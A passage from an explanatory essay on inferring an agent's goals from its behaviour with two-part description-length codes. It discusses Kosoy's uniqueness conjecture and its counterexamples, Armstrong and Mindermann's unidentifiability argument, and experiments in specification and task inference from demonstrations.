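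Kosoy also defines semi-instrumental reward functions, which can depend on the agent's history as well as the present state. For any policy and any environment prior, some function of this wider kind makes the policy optimal, because a degenerate function can use the history to check whether the agent's actions match the policy. She therefore considers the narrower kind a better model of goal-directed behaviour.

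The restriction excludes fewer goals when the environment records the agent's past actions. If the building keeps a log of every turn and the robot can read it, the log is part of the instrumental state. "Make the log match this list" is then a permitted goal, although it takes many bits to state if the list has no pattern. Keeping left is also permitted again, and it takes few bits to state.

Some genuine goals are ruled out because they depend on the past. Suppose someone wants to see every painting in a museum once. They value the next painting only if they haven't already seen it, and their visits may leave no trace outside their own memory. Kosoy discusses a bodyguard robot that must block bullets with its body to save a person. If the robot receives the same special observation forever after its destruction, all futures in which it is destroyed count as one state, so the reward can't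 depend on whether the person survived. She considers letting the robot go on observing the world as a powerless "ghost", but thinks this would be fragile.

Entirely unobservable goods are excluded as well. Kosoy's example is caring about a Flying Spaghetti Monster whose condition has no observable effects. This seems a small loss for goal inference, since an agent could never learn how to serve such a goal better.

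### Mistake or taste?

Restricting utility functions to outcomes doesn't settle how to interpret exceptions. The robot described earlier turned right at eighteen of twenty forks and left at the fifth and thirteenth. It might want to turn right everywhere and have made two mistakes, or it might prefer left at those two forks. If each branch leads somewhere different, both goals can be defined over outcomes.

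If the left turns are mistakes, the index must pick out the robot's list from the 211 lists with at most two left turns, which takes 7.7 bits. If they are preferences, the goal must specify two of the twenty forks, which takes 7.6 bits because there are 190 possible pairs. The index then takes no bits, because only one list fits the goal perfectly. One left turn could also be a preference and the other a mistake. The table leaves out the 5 bits for "prefers right", which all the explanations share.

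| Explanation | Exceptions in the goal | Index | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two mistakes | 0 | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| Two preferences | 7.6 | 0 | 7.6 |
| A preference at the fifth fork and a mistake at the thirteenth | 4.3 | 4.4 | 8.7 |
| A mistake at the fifth fork and a preference at the thirteenth | 4.3 | 4.4 | 8.7 |

The sender must also state how many exceptions the goal has and how many mistakes to allow. If all these numbers have codewords of equal length, this adds the same amount to every row.

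Converting the lengths to probabilities gives about 36% for two preferences, 32% for two mistakes and 16% for each mixed explanation. The probability that the robot prefers left at the fifth fork is only 52%.

The description with two mistakes and the one with two preferences differ in length by log₂(211/190), or 0.15 bits, and only because the index allows for lists with fewer than two mistakes. Otherwise both give the positions of the same two left turns, and the total doesn't depend on which part of the message contains them. More forks don't help to separate the two explanations if the left turns have no pattern. For a thousand forks with a hundred left turns, each explanation needs over 460 bits to locate the turns, and the difference is still only 0.17 bits.

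*Algorithmic statistics revisited* (2015) discusses models of the same form for messages sent through a noisy channel. Each model is a Hamming ball, the set of strings that differ from a central string in at most a given number of places. The centre is the original message and the radius is the maximum number of errors. For the robot, "two mistakes" is a ball of radius two around the list with only right turns, and "two preferences" is a ball of radius zero around the robot's own list. An engineer who uses this model knows that the channel introduces errors, but an observer of the robot doesn't know whether anything comparable happened between its goal and its turns.

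### What would break the tie

Vereshchagin and Shen (2016) acknowledge in *Algorithmic statistics* that their basic theory ignores prior information about an experiment and the chance to repeat it, which are often available in practice. Both can help distinguish mistakes from preferences.

Suppose the robot drives past the same twenty forks ten times and turns left at the fifth and thirteenth every time. The goal with two exceptions still takes 12.6 bits and needs no index. The goal of counting right turns takes 5 bits, but the index locating its twenty left turns among 200 now takes another 90.5. Treating the left turns as preferences makes the description 83 bits shorter.

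Even if the left turns occur at different forks on different laps, the code doesn't clearly classify them as mistakes. A goal could list all twenty exceptions by lap and fork, and the two explanations would again be within 0.17 bits of each other. To break this tie, the utility function must value each fork the same way on every lap. A preference for left at the fifth fork would then make most of the robot's right turns there mistakes. This restriction would be wrong for a robot whose preferences change or that likes to vary its route.

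Repetition also can't distinguish a preference from a systematic error. If the robot's map has the fifth fork reversed, the robot will make the same mistake on every lap. New circumstances can be more informative. If the robot also turns left wherever there is a puddle on the right, "avoid puddles" may be a short addition to the goal that explains many exceptions. Even then, the robot may be avoiding puddles only because it mistakes them for walls.

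A model of errors would give the two explanations different lengths. Suppose the robot makes the wrong turn at each fork independently with a known probability ε. Encoding a mistake then takes log₂[(1 − ε)/ε] bits more than encoding a correct turn, while adding an exception to the goal takes 3.8 bits. These amounts are equal when ε is about 7%. Explaining the robot's behavior with two mistakes gives a description 1.2 bits shorter than explaining it with two preferences if ε is 10%, but 5.7 bits longer if ε is 1%.

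The observer can't get this error rate from the robot's twenty turns. Two left turns in twenty give a rate of 10% only if both were mistakes, which is what the observer is trying to find out. The observer might get the rate by testing the robot's steering on another task, but only if they already know what the robot is trying to do there. This is a small example of Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that one can't infer an agent's preferences without assumptions about how it plans.

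Examining the robot's mechanism could provide the missing information. Random slips might come from a loose motor connection, while a preference might appear as a stored reward for reaching whatever lies to the left of the fifth fork. But not every apparent value inside an agent is a goal. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, discusses recent work suggesting that people may represent both the expected value of actions and the intrinsic reward of outcomes. If the robot did the same, it might assign a high value to turning left because it wants what is there, or because it has misjudged where the branch leads. To tell which, an inspector would have to compare the value of the action with the reward for the outcome.

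The two-part code can use such findings only if someone builds them into the permitted utility functions or the model of errors. One robot might turn left at the fifth fork to reach something it wants, and another because its map has a misprint. If their policies are identical, the code as it stands assigns them the same goal.

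## Can two different goals give equally short codes?

Several goals can describe one policy equally well. If the same set of policies is at least as good as π under two utility functions, g(π|U) is the same for both, and only the number of bits needed to state each function can make one code shorter than the other.

### When a tie is harmless

Scoring the watering device by the percentage of healthy mornings instead of the number multiplies every score by ten, but each policy keeps the same rank and the same at-least-as-good set. The code uses whichever function is shorter to state, and acting on either leads to the same choices. Armstrong and Mindermann, following Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh, call this representational unidentifiability and don't consider it a problem.

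Squaring the utility function is less safe, because it can change the ranking of policies when outcomes depend on chance. The robot's route involves no chance, so squaring the number of right turns doesn't change how its lists rank. But suppose one watering policy guarantees five healthy mornings, and another has an even chance of eight or one. The first has the higher average, 5 against 4.5, but its average square is lower, 25 against 32.5, so squaring reverses the ranking. Whether two utility functions are interchangeable therefore depends on the environments in which someone will use them.

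### When a tie matters

The watering device's best policy gives the right answer at each of the 4,090 records that can arise. The same answers would still be best if the tenth healthy morning were worth a million points and the others one point each, because each evening's choice affects only the next morning. Both goals therefore have a g of 4,090 bits on the uniform baseline. The second goal might take 30 more bits to state, which is the only reason to reject it.

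Now suppose the tank holds enough water for only one evening. If all mornings count equally, the device should use the water as soon as it is confident that the soil is dry. If the tenth morning is worth a million points, it should save the water for the last evening. Someone who programmed a new device with the wrong goal would discover the error only in a drought.

An assistant that tries to do better than the agent has a similar problem even if the environment stays the same. The robot with 18 right turns shares its at-least-as-good set with 210 other lists. Consider a second utility function that gives one point per right turn up to 18, then 20 points for 19 right turns and 19 points for 20. The robot scores 18 on both functions, and the set is the same 211 lists. An assistant that took over the steering would turn right 20 times under the first function and 19 times under the second.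 Because both functions give the same set, the robot's behaviour gives no information about how to rank the lists that score higher than its own, which are the ones the assistant has to choose between.

Kosoy uses "superimitation" to mean taking another agent's policy and pursuing the same goals significantly better. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* she notes that the goal can probably be inferred exactly only when the agent is so capable that nobody could improve on it. For a less capable agent, errors in the inferred goal might cancel the benefit of pursuing it better. She suggests giving the imitator an advantage, such as additional actions and observations, or hardware that can run computations the original agent couldn't. Like the drought, additional actions create options that the original agent never had, so they can make a previously harmless tie between goals harmful.

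### Watching the agent in several environments

Amin and Singh's other category is experimental unidentifiability, where several goals fit the behaviour in one environment but would lead to different behaviour in others. Armstrong and Mindermann explain that an observer can resolve this ambiguity by seeing optimal policies in a class of environments that covers all possible dynamics.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, study the kind of ambiguity that squaring creates. They assume that an observer knows how many points the agent gets for each step, but not the function that determines how much the agent values each possible total. The agent maximises the expected value of this function, which represents its attitude to risk. Even with complete knowledge of the policy and the environment, the observer can usually narrow the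 function down only to a set. Lazzati and Metelli prove that some members of this set can predict the wrong behaviour when the environment's dynamics or rewards change. Choosing an arbitrary member can also cause large errors when imitating the agent or estimating how much it would value some other behaviour. They show that demonstrations from several environments reduce the problem.

An agent's choices between a sure payment and a gamble can narrow down its utilities. Suppose an agent can take €50 for certain or a gamble that pays €150 with probability p and nothing otherwise. Set the utility of nothing at 0 and the utility of €150 at 1, and let u be the unknown utility of €50. The agent takes the €50 whenever u is greater than p. If it does so when p is 1/2, then u lies between 1/2 and 1. An offer with p = 3/4 halves that interval again. If each offer sets p at the midpoint of the remaining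 interval, then after ten offers u lies in an interval of width 1/1,024.

For just one of these offers, the code saves nothing, because recording the choice takes one bit and so does stating u precisely enough to imply it. The code can save bits if the policy covers many offers, such as 1,000 with values of p spread evenly between 0 and 1. Any agent of this kind takes the €50 up to some value of p and gambles above it, so only 1,001 patterns of answers are possible. Stating u precisely enough to fix all 1,000 answers therefore takes about 10 bits. The uniform baseline takes 1,000 bits, so the saving is about 990 bits, minus the bits needed to describe the general form of the goal.

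A policy is a complete rule, so it already covers what the agent would do in environments nobody has tried. An observer who has the whole policy can therefore get the benefit of testing the agent in several environments by widening the environment prior. If the watering device has a gauge on its tank, its policy table includes what it would do in a drought. Giving droughts some probability makes those entries count towards its score, and the two goals no longer tie. If the device has no gauge, it can't react to a drought, and widening the prior to include droughts doesn't reveal how it values the tenth morning.

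### Kosoy's uniqueness conjecture

A Solomonoff prior is the extreme case of this widening, because it gives some probability to every environment that a program can simulate. With this prior, Kosoy expects the inferred utility function of a policy with very high g₀ to stay reasonably stable when the language for measuring complexity changes. She doesn't expect this for every policy, since "there is no canonical way to ascribe a utility function to a rock". Here g₀ is the version of her agency measure that treats the environment prior as known.

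To simplify the question, she considers policies whose g₀ is infinite and which are the ideal policy, AIXI, for some computable utility function. Even then she expects some ambiguity, because small changes to rewards that occur only a limited number of times may not affect what is best. She therefore conjectures something weaker than full uniqueness. Two utility functions U₁ and U₂ are locally equivalent if, around every infinite history x, there are numbers α > 0 and β such that

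U₁(y) = αU₂(y) + β

for every history y that agrees with x for long enough. The values of α and β can differ from one opening stretch of history to another. So once enough has happened, the two functions differ only in scale and starting point. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* conjectures that if the same policy is AIXI for two computable utility functions, the functions are locally equivalent.

In *All of Frank_R's Comments + Replies*, the reader Frank_R asked whether squaring a utility function would leave its best policy unchanged, which would make the conjecture too strong. Kosoy answered that it wouldn't in general, because squaring changes expected values. Frank_R also asked about changing the utility of an outcome that the best policy never brings about. In Go, for instance, making a strange losing position worth −1.01 instead of −1 shouldn't affect the winning strategy.

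Kosoy agreed that this makes the conjecture false as stated. In her own example, utilities lie between 0 and 1, and there is an action that the ideal policy never takes. U₂ equals U₁ everywhere except after that action, where U₂ is always 0. This change can only make the rejected action worse, so the policy is still ideal. If U₁ varies after that action, no positive α can turn one utility function into the other, because U₂ is constant there.

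This construction works for any ideal policy that rejects some action, including one with an infinite g₀. In the infinite case, simplicity doesn't help choose between U₁ and U₂. U₂ takes more bits to state, but subtracting any finite number of bits from infinity leaves infinity, so both functions reach the maximum. For a policy with a finite g₀, the extra bits would count against U₂.

### A counterexample with a lamp

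One of Kosoy's proposed repairs is to let utility depend only on observations, so that no function can single out a rejected action. Another commenter on the agenda found a counterexample to this version. Suppose a lamp shows blue or red at each step, and the agent presses button A or button B between steps. Let k be the number of times the lamp shows blue before it first shows red, and let

U₁ = 1 − 2^−k and U₂ = 1 − 3^−k.

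Both functions equal 1 if the lamp stays blue forever. The commenter chose a programming language that gives probability 3/4 to an environment in which the lamp starts blue, then shows blue after A and red after B. All other environments share the remaining 1/4.

After n blues, an agent that has pressed only A still gives the favoured environment a probability of at least 3/4. Under U₁, pressing A again leaves the expected utility below 1 by at most

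3/4 × 2^−(n+1) + 1/4 × 2^−n = 5/8 × 2^−n.

Pressing B leaves it below 1 by at least 3/4 × 2^−n, so A is better. Under U₂, pressing A leaves the value below 1 by at most 1/2 × 3^−n, and pressing B by at least 3/4 × 3^−n. Always pressing A is therefore ideal for both functions.

The functions aren't locally equivalent around the history in which the lamp is always blue. Both equal 1 at that history, so α + β = 1. Histories with n blues followed by only reds get arbitrarily close to it as n grows, and for them the equation requires 2^−n = α × 3^−n, or α = (3/2)^n. No single α can satisfy this for every large n.

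U₁ and U₂ reward the same thing but discount it at different rates. U₁ values each further blue at half as much as the one before it, and U₂ at a third as much. The difference would matter if the agent were offered a new choice. Suppose that after n blues it can have exactly one more, or take a gamble with a 60% chance of blue forever and a 40% chance of red at once. Under U₁, one more blue gains half of the remaining utility, so the gamble is better because it gains 60% on average. Under U₂, one more blue gains two-thirds, so the certain blue is better.

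The commenter's policy is very simple, and its g₀ is no more than a constant. It is closer to Kosoy's rock than to the highly capable agents for which she expected uniqueness. The commenter suspected that the problem remains when g₀ is infinite but found it hard to construct an example, since the policy would have to be uncomputable. The discussion does not settle the infinite case for utility functions that depend only on observations.

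Kosoy proposed four repairs altogether. The table sets out how each one fares against her own example and the lamp.

| Repair | Setting utility to 0 after a rejected action | The lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Utility depends only on observations | Ruled out | Still a counterexample |
| Rewards depend only on the instrumental state | Ruled out if the action leaves no trace | Not settled |
| Compare the functions only on histories the policy can produce | Ruled out | Still a counterexample |
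| The policy must be optimal even after actions it would never take | Ruled out only if no other policy is optimal | Not settled |

Comparing the functions only on histories that the policy can produce doesn't rule out the lamp example. An agent that always presses A might still see any sequence of colours, because the prior allows for other environments. Kosoy also worried that this restriction might be too weak for superimitation, where the imitator will do things the original agent wouldn't.

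Requiring the policy to be optimal after every action is not enough to exclude U₂. Once utility is constant, every policy is optimal, so the original policy passes the test on U₂ as well. Adding the condition that no other policy is optimal would exclude U₂, but Kosoy said it was unclear how to extend this fix to agents with a finite g. In the lamp example, an agent that presses B and still sees blue has learned that it is not in the favoured environment, and the calculation above no longer shows what it should do next.

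### Changing the programming language

The lamp goals differ in length only because one has a 3 where the other has a 2, and a different language could reverse that difference. If translating between two languages adds at most c bits in either direction, the length of each goal changes by at most c bits, and the gap between two goals by at most 2c. With the uniform baseline, g doesn't depend on the language, so changing the language can't reverse a lead of more than 2c bits.

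If c is 200, the limit is 400 bits. Counting all ten healthy mornings fixes 4,090 of the watering device's answers, while counting only the first five fixes 122. No language within the limit can close that gap if the goals are about equally long. But a language with a short command for "the final step" might reverse the 30-bit lead over the goal with the valuable tenth morning.

A baseline that favours simple policies makes this worse. In a computable environment, no goal can then save more than a constant number of bits, which was 350 in the earlier example. All goals that save anything therefore lie between 0 and 350 bits, and a change of language could reorder them in any way that changes each gap by at most 400 bits. The language also affects the baseline, which can move them further. Kosoy's result that g₀ changes by at most a constant helps little here, because it limits only the change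 in the highest value, and a different utility function may attain that value.

### If the agent might be irrational

So far we have assumed that the agent is good at pursuing its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann drop this assumption by pairing each reward function with a planner that may be biased or mistaken.

For any policy π, there are three pairs of a reward and a planner that produce π but that no one would accept as an account of a person. The first has a reward of zero and a planner that outputs π whatever the reward. The second rewards each action that π would take, and its planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. The third penalizes each action that π would take, and its planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward. All three are almost as simple as the simplest pair that fits π, because a short program can run that simplest pair to obtain π and then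 build any of the three from it.

They also conjecture that a sensible pair is considerably more complex than these, because it has to specify how biased the person is in every situation. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair would have to account for such differences. One critic objected that the simplest way to generate a person's behaviour might still use their real planner and reward, however complex both are, and that a similar argument would stop physicists from separating the laws of nature from the initial conditions. The objection weakens the conjecture somewhat. But whether or not the critic is right, reversing both signs of a sensible pair gives another that is about as simple, so simplicity can't distinguish the two.

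According to Kosoy, their position is that behaviour alone can't justify ascribing a utility function. She argues the opposite, giving g₀ as her reason. The two-part code shares the two relevant features of g₀: it fixes the planner, and with a baseline that favours simple policies, it gives no credit for copying the policy into the utility function.

| Planner and reward | Corresponding utility function | Saving |
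|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward, which is zero | Constant | Below zero, since g is 0 |
| Seeks reward for following π | Degenerate | About zero at most |
| Avoids reward, with a penalty for following π | The degenerate function's negative | Far below zero if π is complex, since g is 0 |
| A sensible pair with both signs reversed | −U | Below zero if π is the best policy for U and others do better on −U |

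The watering device and the goal of wilted mornings were an example of the last row.

This answers the three constructed pairs, but a real goal must also shorten the policy's description more than they do. It can under the uncomputable environment prior that Kosoy's reply relies on. In an ordinary computable environment, the reduction in length may be within a constant of zero for both the real goal and the degenerate one.

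The assumption of competence also remains, and a thought experiment by Armstrong shows its effect. An agent repeatedly presses one of two buttons, and changes buttons whenever an outsider presses a switch. The agent might want to press the first button, with the switch acting as coercive brain surgery. It might want to press the second, with the switch releasing it from a constraint. Or the switch might change which button it enjoys.

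Suppose there are ten turns and the outsider presses the switch before each one with probability 1/2. There are 2,046 possible records of the switch at the moments when the agent must choose. A utility function that changes with the switch determines the agent's choice for every record, so its g is 2,046 bits on the uniform baseline. If the goal is "press the first button", the agent succeeds on an average of five turns out of ten. At least half of all policies do at least as well, so g is at most one bit, and the same is true of the second button. The shortest code will use the goal that changes with the switch because it is the only one at which the agent never fails. If the switch really were brain surgery, this would be the wrong answer, and no further observation of the buttons could correct it.

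Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "normative assumptions" for the beliefs needed to rule out such readings. Kosoy accepts such an assumption for people. She argues that calling an AI system "aligned" or "safe" only makes sense within a model in which people have approximately well-defined values and act on them. She also points out that people often change their behaviour when they learn it was irrational, which suggests that the irrationality isn't part of what they want. A complete policy contains some of this evidence because it includes how someone would behave after learning about a bias, but the code has no rule for treating that later behaviour as better evidence of what the person wants than the earlier behaviour.

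### Simple substitutes for what people want

A commenter on Armstrong's post proposed requiring a simple reward function and a planner that is effective at maximising it, which is close to what the two-part code does. The commenter also warned that this rule tends to find simple instrumental subgoals, which an agent pursues for the sake of something else. For example, a person who earns money to look after their family might do well on both "have money" and "look after the family", and money is probably easier to define.

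A comment on the PreDCA proposal compares two utility functions. One measures human happiness by certain chemical states in the brain. The other measures it as people would understand it if they were much wiser, and doesn't count putting everyone's brain in a vat as a good outcome. The first is probably simpler. The commenter expected an average person's behaviour to do about equally well on both, so Kosoy's formula would favour the chemical version. If the wiser version took 100 more bits to state and g were the same for both, the odds would be 2^100 to 1 in favour of the chemical version.

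Widening the environment prior might help, because most people would refuse the vat, and their policies include that refusal. But refusing affects the score only in proportion to the probability of being offered the vat. Suppose a person's everyday mistakes lower their score on the wiser goal by five points, while all the situations where the two goals conflict are worth one point in total. A policy that always accepts the vat can still outscore the person by making fewer everyday mistakes. That policy belongs to the at-least-as-good set, so the person's refusal may add very little to g.

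## What happened when such codes were computed from behaviour?

A whole policy includes what a person would do if offered the vat, but an observer sees only what the person actually does. The watering device makes ten decisions in ten days, while its policy table has 306,783,378 entries. A goal that correctly predicts all ten decisions saves ten bits compared with coding each one as a coin toss. If the goal takes 300 bits to state, an observer has to watch more than thirty ten-day runs before using the goal shortens the description of the observed behaviour, even though the goal saves 3,790 bits on the whole policy.

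People who infer goals from behaviour have hoped for such savings from the start. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Ng and Russell wrote in 2000 that a reward function often gives a "much more parsimonious description of behavior". Most of the experiments that come closest to measuring these savings date from 2017 to 2024.

### From a whole policy to a record of actions

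The first part of the code still states the utility function. The second part now lists the agent's actions in order, and each action takes −log₂ p bits, where p is its predicted probability under that utility function. The receiver gets the observations separately, because only the actions have to be predicted from the utility function.

To turn a goal into probabilities for actions, one needs a model of how well the agent pursues it. The at-least-as-good set could provide one, but the receiver would have to add up the baseline probabilities of all its policies. Experimenters have instead used the maximum-entropy policy, which is as random as possible while still reaching a given average score. Suppose the current situation s contains everything that matters for what happens next. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* proves that there is then exactly one such policy for each achievable average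 score, and that its probabilities have the form

p(a | s) = e^(βQ(s, a)) / Σ e^(βQ(s, a′)).

The sum runs over all available actions a′. Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in situation s, including what follows if the agent keeps choosing in the same partly random way. A program can calculate Q by working backwards from the last decision, so it never has to list the policies. The number β measures the agent's competence. At β = 0 the agent acts at random, and as β grows it chooses the best action more reliably. The sender transmits β instead of the threshold.

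For the robot that turned right at 18 of 20 forks, this gives the gradual distribution described earlier, under which the list of turns takes 1.7 bits more than the index. The gap matters little for longer behaviour. Suppose a robot turns right at k of N forks, where k is more than half of N, and let P be the probability of its list of turns if it goes right at each fork with probability k/N. Every list in the at-least-as-good set S has at least as many right turns as the robot's, so it is at least as probable. These probabilities sum to at most one, so P is at most 1/|S|.

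P can't be much smaller than that either. There are N + 1 possible numbers of right turns, and k is the most probable of them, so the lists with exactly k right turns have a total probability of at least 1/(N + 1). These lists are equally probable, and there are at most |S| of them. Therefore

log₂|S| ≤ −log₂ P ≤ log₂|S| + log₂(N + 1).

| Forks | Right turns | Index (bits) | Maximum-entropy code (bits) | Difference |
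|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 7.7 | 9.4 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 464.6 | 469.0 | 4.4 |
| 100,000 | 90,000 | 46,891.8 | 46,899.6 | 7.7 |

Most of the remaining difference disappears once the message length includes the bits that state the threshold or β. With 1,000 forks, stating one of the 1,001 possible scores takes 10 bits. The probability 0.9 needs to be stated only roughly, like Wallace and Boulton's rounded averages, so it takes about half as many bits.

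This argument relies on a score that sums many small, separate contributions. A task that can only succeed or fail is even simpler. If the agent succeeds with probability 0.8 and the world is deterministic, the maximum-entropy code for a successful path is only log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.3 bits, longer than the index.

### Scoring a task by how rarely chance achieves it

In *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (2017), Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues inferred tasks of this succeed-or-fail kind. Their robot moves around a grid and has to reach a yellow recharging tile without touching red lava. If it steps in blue water, it must cross a brown drying tile before it recharges.

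Let r be the probability that a run of random actions succeeds at a task. If n demonstrations all succeed, the task scores n log₂(1/r) bits. For example, if one random run in a thousand succeeds, five successful demonstrations give the task a score of about 50 bits. This score is the sum of g over the demonstrations, with random actions as the baseline and the successful paths as the at-least-as-good set.

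If only a fraction q of the demonstrations succeed, the score becomes

n [q log₂(q/r) + (1 − q) log₂((1 − q)/(1 − r))].

This formula alone would give a task and its opposite the same score, so the method rules out any task at which the demonstrator does worse than chance. This again assumes that the demonstrator is competent.

In the experiment, the robot started with the rules to recharge and avoid lava, and had to learn the rule about drying off from five demonstrations. A small grammar generated 930 candidate rules, including odd ones such as "be wet before entering lava". When one rule implies another and the same demonstrations satisfy both, the stricter rule has a lower r and a higher score, so the search could skip many candidates and calculate r for only 172. It took about 95 seconds and found exactly the missing rule.

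The method leaves out the first part of the two-part code, the length of the task description, so it always selects the strictest rule that fits the demonstrations. If the grammar could express "follow one of these five paths", the method would have chosen that degenerate task over the correct one. Giving all 930 candidates codewords of equal length would add 9.9 bits to each and leave their order unchanged. The method therefore relies on its choice of grammar to exclude overly specific tasks, which the K(U) term penalises in the full code.

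Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues preferred such tasks to numerical rewards partly because a reward can stop producing the intended behaviour when the environment changes. They fitted a reward function to demonstrations of recharging while avoiding lava. When they removed one recharging tile, the path with the highest reward went through the lava.

### Adding the length of the task

*Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2019) took the next step by using a maximum-entropy policy that can't anticipate chance events, together with a prior over tasks. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, then built the closest working version of the two-part code. Their algorithm, DISS, looks for the task with the lowest energy, where

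energy = size of the task + θ × surprise of the demonstrations.

The surprise is minus the logarithm of the demonstrations' probability under the task's maximum-entropy policy. Each task is a finite automaton, a machine that reads the colours of the tiles the robot visits. Each colour either moves the machine along an arrow to another state or leaves it where it is, and the run succeeds if the machine ends in an accepting state. The task's size is the number of bits needed to describe its states and arrows.

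There are infinitely many automata, and one can't improve an automaton by adjusting it smoothly, as one would a numerical reward. DISS gets around this by inventing examples of success and failure:

1. It draws an automaton that agrees with the examples collected so far, favouring small ones. At first there are no examples.
2. It computes the maximum-entropy policy for that automaton and works out at which points in the demonstrations a change in the value of departing would most reduce the surprise.
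3. It picks a path that departs at one of those points and reverses its label, from success to failure or the other way round.
4. It adds the path to the examples and starts again.

The search sometimes accepts a worse task to avoid getting stuck, and does so less often as it goes on. Every ten rounds, it returns to one of the best tasks found so far.

The test world is an 8-by-8 grid where wind pushes the robot down with probability 1/32 at each move. In one demonstration, the robot goes straight to a recharging tile. In the other, it slips into water, visits a drying tile and then carries on. If the task were only to recharge and avoid lava, this detour would be surprising because a more direct route was available. Marking the direct route as a failure makes the detour less surprising, and one of the smallest automata consistent with the new label requires the robot to dry off first.

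Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues ran two experiments with θ set to 1. In the first, they gave DISS both demonstrations in full and allowed any automaton over the four colours. In the second, they gave it only an unfinished version of the detour, but restricted the search to tasks that require recharging and avoiding lava. For comparison, they also tried picking the points of departure at random, and listing automata from smallest to largest.

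| Running time in seconds | DISS | Random departures | Listing by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two full demonstrations, any task | 542 | 764 | 617 |
| One unfinished demonstration, two rules known | 353 | 464 | 820 |

DISS found tasks with much lower energy than either alternative, and in the second experiment it found a probable one in fewer than six rounds. In both experiments, its best automaton required the robot to dry off between getting wet and recharging. In the first experiment, the energy dropped sharply at round 15, when the search found that one colour leads to a state from which the run cannot succeed, whatever tiles come later.

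The automata still differed from the true task in what they allowed after certain tiles. On this grid, with 15 steps to plan, those differences hardly affected behaviour, and many of the alternatives had exactly the same energy. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of demonstrations. For instance, demonstrations on a grid without lava can't show that the robot should avoid lava.

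DISS keeps both parts of the two-part code, but some of its assumptions don't appear in the energy. The experimenters removed white tiles from the examples and merged repeated colours, which favours automata that don't count. They also fixed the agent's competence instead of adding its description to the code length. They set the value of success to 10, which in a world without wind would make each successful path e^10, or about 22,000, times as probable as each failing one. The resulting policy is close to a random draw from the successful paths, so the hard at-least-as-good set would have given nearly the same code lengths.

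### How the language changed the answer

Lauffer, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Deterministic Finite Automata Decompositions from Examples and Demonstrations*, ran DISS on the same grid but described a task as several small automata, all of which must accept the run. This description can be much shorter than one large automaton. For example, a single automaton needed nine states to combine two simple rules about the order of colours.

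On the grid, DISS now recovered the true task exactly, as three small automata. It needed fewer than 60 invented examples and took about as long as before. The demonstrations were the same, so the improvement came from the language. Theorists can dismiss the choice of language as a constant, but it can decide the result when there are only two demonstrations. This language can join separate rules, which suits a task that people naturally state as separate rules, and the experiment doesn't show how well it would work on other kinds of task.

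Under their formula for the automaton's size, two demonstrations provide little evidence. In an automaton with four states and four colours, each arrow takes 6 bits: 2 for the colour and 2 for the state at each end. Choosing among four directions for 15 steps takes 30 bits, so predicting two such demonstrations perfectly would save 60 bits, which is only enough to offset ten arrows.

The units matter at this scale too. Both papers give size in bits but measure surprise with natural logarithms. If these units are taken literally, a θ of 1 counts each bit of surprise as only 0.69 bits, which is the same as setting η to 0.69 in the adjusted MDL rule. But Lauffer and colleagues' size formula also uses natural logarithms, which would remove most of the mismatch.

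When DISS returns the wrong task, either the wrong task has a shorter description or the search has missed a better one. *L\*LM* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence for the second explanation. It combined DISS with a language model, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, which was given a description of the task. In each round, the search could query the model up to 32 times about whether a sequence of colours was acceptable, and the model could answer "yes", "no" or "unsure".

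Without questions, the search never found an automaton with energy as low as the true task's before it ran out of rounds, but with questions it often found one, and many runs found the exact task. The demonstrations still mattered, since even with all the rules in the description the search needed 5 to 15 rounds. The energy doesn't include the language model's knowledge, which works like background information the sender and receiver already share.

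### Goal or mechanism?

The experiments above all assume that the demonstrator has a task. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, instead asked whether a goal explains a system's behaviour better than a mechanical rule does. They describe an agent by a utility function and the probability that it fails to take the best action, and a "device" by a rule that turns inputs directly into outputs. They give each type of explanation a prior probability of 1/2, then use Bayes' rule to compare how well the two types predict the behaviour.

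Their theory gives more weight to simple goals and simple devices, as the two-part code does. With a universal prior, it has the limit described earlier, because a device's program can include the planner. They suggest a prior that also penalises devices for computing time. Nearly everything may then look like an agent, because the time an agent spends planning isn't counted. To offset this, they propose doubling the number of bits counted for each goal, which is a makeshift way to settle how heavily to weight computation.

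The experiments used a simpler setting, in which a triangle moved around a grid with four coloured balloons. The only possible goals were to reach the red, green, blue or magenta balloon. Each goal had a prior weight of 1/4, so naming any goal took 2 bits. A device chose its move based on its previous move and the type of cell in front of it, which gives 24 possible contexts and 4^24 possible rules. The table gives the code lengths for six paths, converted to bits.

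| Behaviour | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 26.0 | 54.1 |
| Going straight to the magenta balloon | 26.2 | 16.3 |
| Reaching the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 120.5 | 103.9 |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 29.0 | 65.7 |
| Heading for magenta, then switching to green | 93.0 | 43.7 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 204.3 | 207.9 |

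Listing a path move by move takes 2 bits per move. The circling triangle's path takes 50 bits this way, and describing the triangle as an agent takes more. The clumsy trip to the blue balloon takes 132 bits move by move, and describing it by its goal saves 28 bits. The odds in favour of an agent are nearly 100,000 to 1, even though the trip took almost twice as long as necessary. The random path takes 200 bits, and neither explanation saves any.

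The triangle that switches balloons is classified as an agent only if the code allows its goal to change. With a single fixed goal, the agent description takes 132.9 bits, which is longer than the device description. Orseau and colleagues allowed goal changes by giving each possible sequence of goals some probability, with lower probabilities for sequences that switch often. This adds few bits per switch without letting the code explain every move by a new goal.

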